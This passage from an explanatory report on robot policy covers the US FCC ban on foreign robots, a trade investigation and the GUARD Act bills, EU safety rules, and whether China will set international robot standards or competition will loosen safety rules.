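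A maker can ask the Department of War (the Defense Department) for an exemption. But applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Few Chinese makers are likely to qualify.

The officials who requested the ban feared that foreign robots could spy on Americans, that someone could take control of them remotely, and that the US could become dependent on foreign supplies. Remote control is partly a physical danger, but an American robot with the same security flaw can still get FCC authorisation, and the FCC didn't mention falls or collisions in its announcement.

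The ban could also make older robots less safe. Morrison Foerster points out that any new variant of an authorised device needs a new authorisation, so a Chinese maker that wanted to add a second brake to a robot already on sale might need the FCC's permission. In October 2026 the agency granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an older robot. But a maker that can no longer sell new models in the US has little reason to apply for one.

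Software is easier to change for now. The FCC's notice, quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, permits consumer-protecting updates until at least 1 January 2029. A robot sold in December 2028 would be guaranteed permission to receive these updates for only a few weeks, while the EU will normally require five years of updates.

### Trade talks and bills in Congress

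The Commerce Department began a separate trade investigation on 2 September 2025. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025), it covered robots and computer-controlled machinery in general. The factors officials would consider include foreigners' ability to "weaponize" imported machines, according to ArentFox Schiff, another law firm. The factors it lists that deal with foreign control don't include injuries to workers.

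On 28 October 2026, President Trump announced that the investigation had found that robot imports threaten national security, largely because American factories can't make enough robots themselves (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*, 2026). He chose to negotiate rather than impose tariffs immediately. The 180-day negotiating period ends on 26 April 2027, according to Sun (2026) in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*. Tariffs could follow, according to Stan (2026) in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*.

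Tariffs could affect American-made robots as well as Chinese humanoids. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商*, reports a former robotics executive's concern that the United States lacks domestic suppliers of sensors, actuators and precision gears. American robot makers buy many of these parts abroad, so a tariff on them could raise the cost of the robots the policy is meant to encourage.

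Congress has two separate proposals called the GUARD Act. One is part of the annual defence bill that the House passed on 22 July 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026). By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed their own version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

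The other GUARD Act, H.R. 9129, would order security reviews of humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. Any robot not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in late July, and a few days later the FCC did much of what the bill proposed and applied the ban to every foreign country. The bill could still matter, because a future administration could reverse a security finding more easily than repeal a law.

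The bill's supporters combine security and trade arguments. In Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar says that Chinese robots contain back doors for spying and that subsidised prices could bankrupt American makers. The published flaws in Unitree's robots give the spying claim some support, though they don't show that anyone built them in for the Chinese government. The claim about prices doesn't depend on whether the robots are secure.

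This table sorts the main measures by purpose:

| Measure | Main purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Physical safety | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, listed sensitive uses | Safety and individual rights | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security | Reporting duty in force; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| US workplace safety law | Physical safety | In force, no robot-specific standard |
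| FCC Covered List | Security and supply chains | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| US trade investigation | Trade and industrial capacity | Talks until 26 April 2027 |
| GUARD Act in the defence bill | Security | Passed by the House in July |
| GUARD Act, H.R. 9129 | Security and trade | Subcommittee hearing in July |
| U.S. Senate's *ROBOT Act of 2025* (2025) | Security | Introduced in 2025 |

### Will China write the world's standards?

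*China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, from the opinion newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics, argues that China will set a domestic standard, build a huge industry around it and then export the standard as the world's norm. It compares this to what China did with 5G and high-speed rail.

Rail is a better example than 5G of Chinese standards spreading abroad. Indonesia's first high-speed line, opened in 2023, uses Chinese trains and largely Chinese standards. 5G was an international standard from the start, and Chinese companies gained influence by contributing to it alongside European, American and South Korean ones. China's own 3G standard, which it developed first at home, had almost no users abroad. China makes most of the world's electric cars, but those it sells in Europe have the European charging socket. Large production gives a country influence, but regulators in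 a big foreign market can still enforce their own rules.

China has had one clear success in robot standards. It led the work on IEC 63310, a standard for robots that help older people at home. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical products, published it in 2025. This only narrowly supports the newsletter's claim that China leads on elder-care robots, because the standard covers how well the robots perform, while ISO 13482 covers their safety.

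China has more often followed than led on safety standards. Its factory robot standard is based on an older ISO one, and engineers from American companies, including Boston Dynamics and Agility, have been prominent in drafting the ISO standard for balancing robots. China may have a better chance of leading on subjects that have no international standard yet, such as planning tests, data formats and identity codes.

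At ISO and the IEC, each country has one vote, however many robots it makes. As in China's own committees, just over a quarter of the votes can block a draft, so if 30 countries voted, eight could stop a Chinese proposal. China's influence comes mainly from proposing projects and sending experts to write the first draft, which others then tend to amend rather than replace. In some projects at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, each member company has a vote, so China could have much more influence there if its 140 humanoid makers joined.

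Even a published international standard is voluntary until someone adopts it. In the EU, a maker could rely on it to show compliance only after the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it. In the United States, an industry group would normally publish a national version, and employers or courts might then treat it as good practice. World trade rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. That rule would apply to a Chinese proposal that became an IEC standard, but not to a Chinese national (GB) standard.

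Purely Chinese standards are more likely to spread in countries that buy many Chinese robots and have few experts who can write their own rules. Chang and colleagues found that Asia and Europe are the largest export markets for China's industrial robots. A government in South-East Asia could copy a Chinese standard into a tender only because the supplier is already certified to it. Doing so would spread both China's useful common tests and its low minimum scores for grasping.

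### Will competition loosen the rules?

Some fear that other governments will weaken their rules so that their own companies can keep up with China. People who argue for lighter rules are usually talking about AI in general rather than robots in particular. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of heavy regulation. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

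For robots, the best evidence that competition with China is loosening safety rules is the EU's omnibus, which delayed the duties for AI in products and removed most of them for machinery. But the official reason was overlapping rules, a real problem that machinery makers had complained about without needing to invoke China. The Machinery Regulation, which newly requires outside assessment of some safety systems that use machine learning, still takes effect in January. If the Commission's promised AI requirements turn out weak or years late, the fear of loosening will look much better founded.

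Chang and colleagues warn that European robot makers could be overtaken as European carmakers were, but they recommend monitoring supply chains rather than cutting safety rules. The United States had few safety rules to loosen because it had no federal standard for humanoids. Competition has led it to tighten rules on who may sell robots, but not to add rules on how robots must behave around people.

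The opposite argument is that access to rich markets makes Chinese products safer. The history of Chinese cars in Europe gives this some support. In 2007 a Chinese saloon, the Brilliance BS6, earned one star out of five in a German crash test, and the result badly damaged the brand's prospects in Europe. By 2022 several Chinese models were earning five stars. Chinese carmakers were improving for other reasons too, but European crash ratings gave them a clear target and a commercial reason to meet it.

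Safer exports don't automatically mean safer robots in China. Suppose European rules require extra parts that cost $c$ per robot, and keeping a separate, cheaper version for China costs $F$ a year. A maker that sells $N$ robots a year in China will save money by using the safer design everywhere if

$$c \times N < F.$$

Suppose the safety parts required abroad cost 3,000 yuan per robot, and making a separate version for China without them costs 5 million yuan a year. A maker that sells fewer than about 1,667 robots a year in China would save money by putting the parts in all its robots. One that sells 5,000 there would save 10 million yuan a year by leaving the parts out of its Chinese robots, unless Chinese buyers or courts made it pay for the difference. Foreign requirements for market access are therefore most likely to improve safety in China when the improvement costs almost nothing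 per robot, as with better software for detecting people.

AgiBot announced in 2025 that its A2 humanoid had certificates for China, Europe and the United States, so at least one large maker thinks foreign approval helps to sell robots. But the American certificate, from the FCC, covered radio equipment. The July ban has since stopped most new Chinese models from getting one, so Europe is now the large, rich market best placed to demand safer robots.
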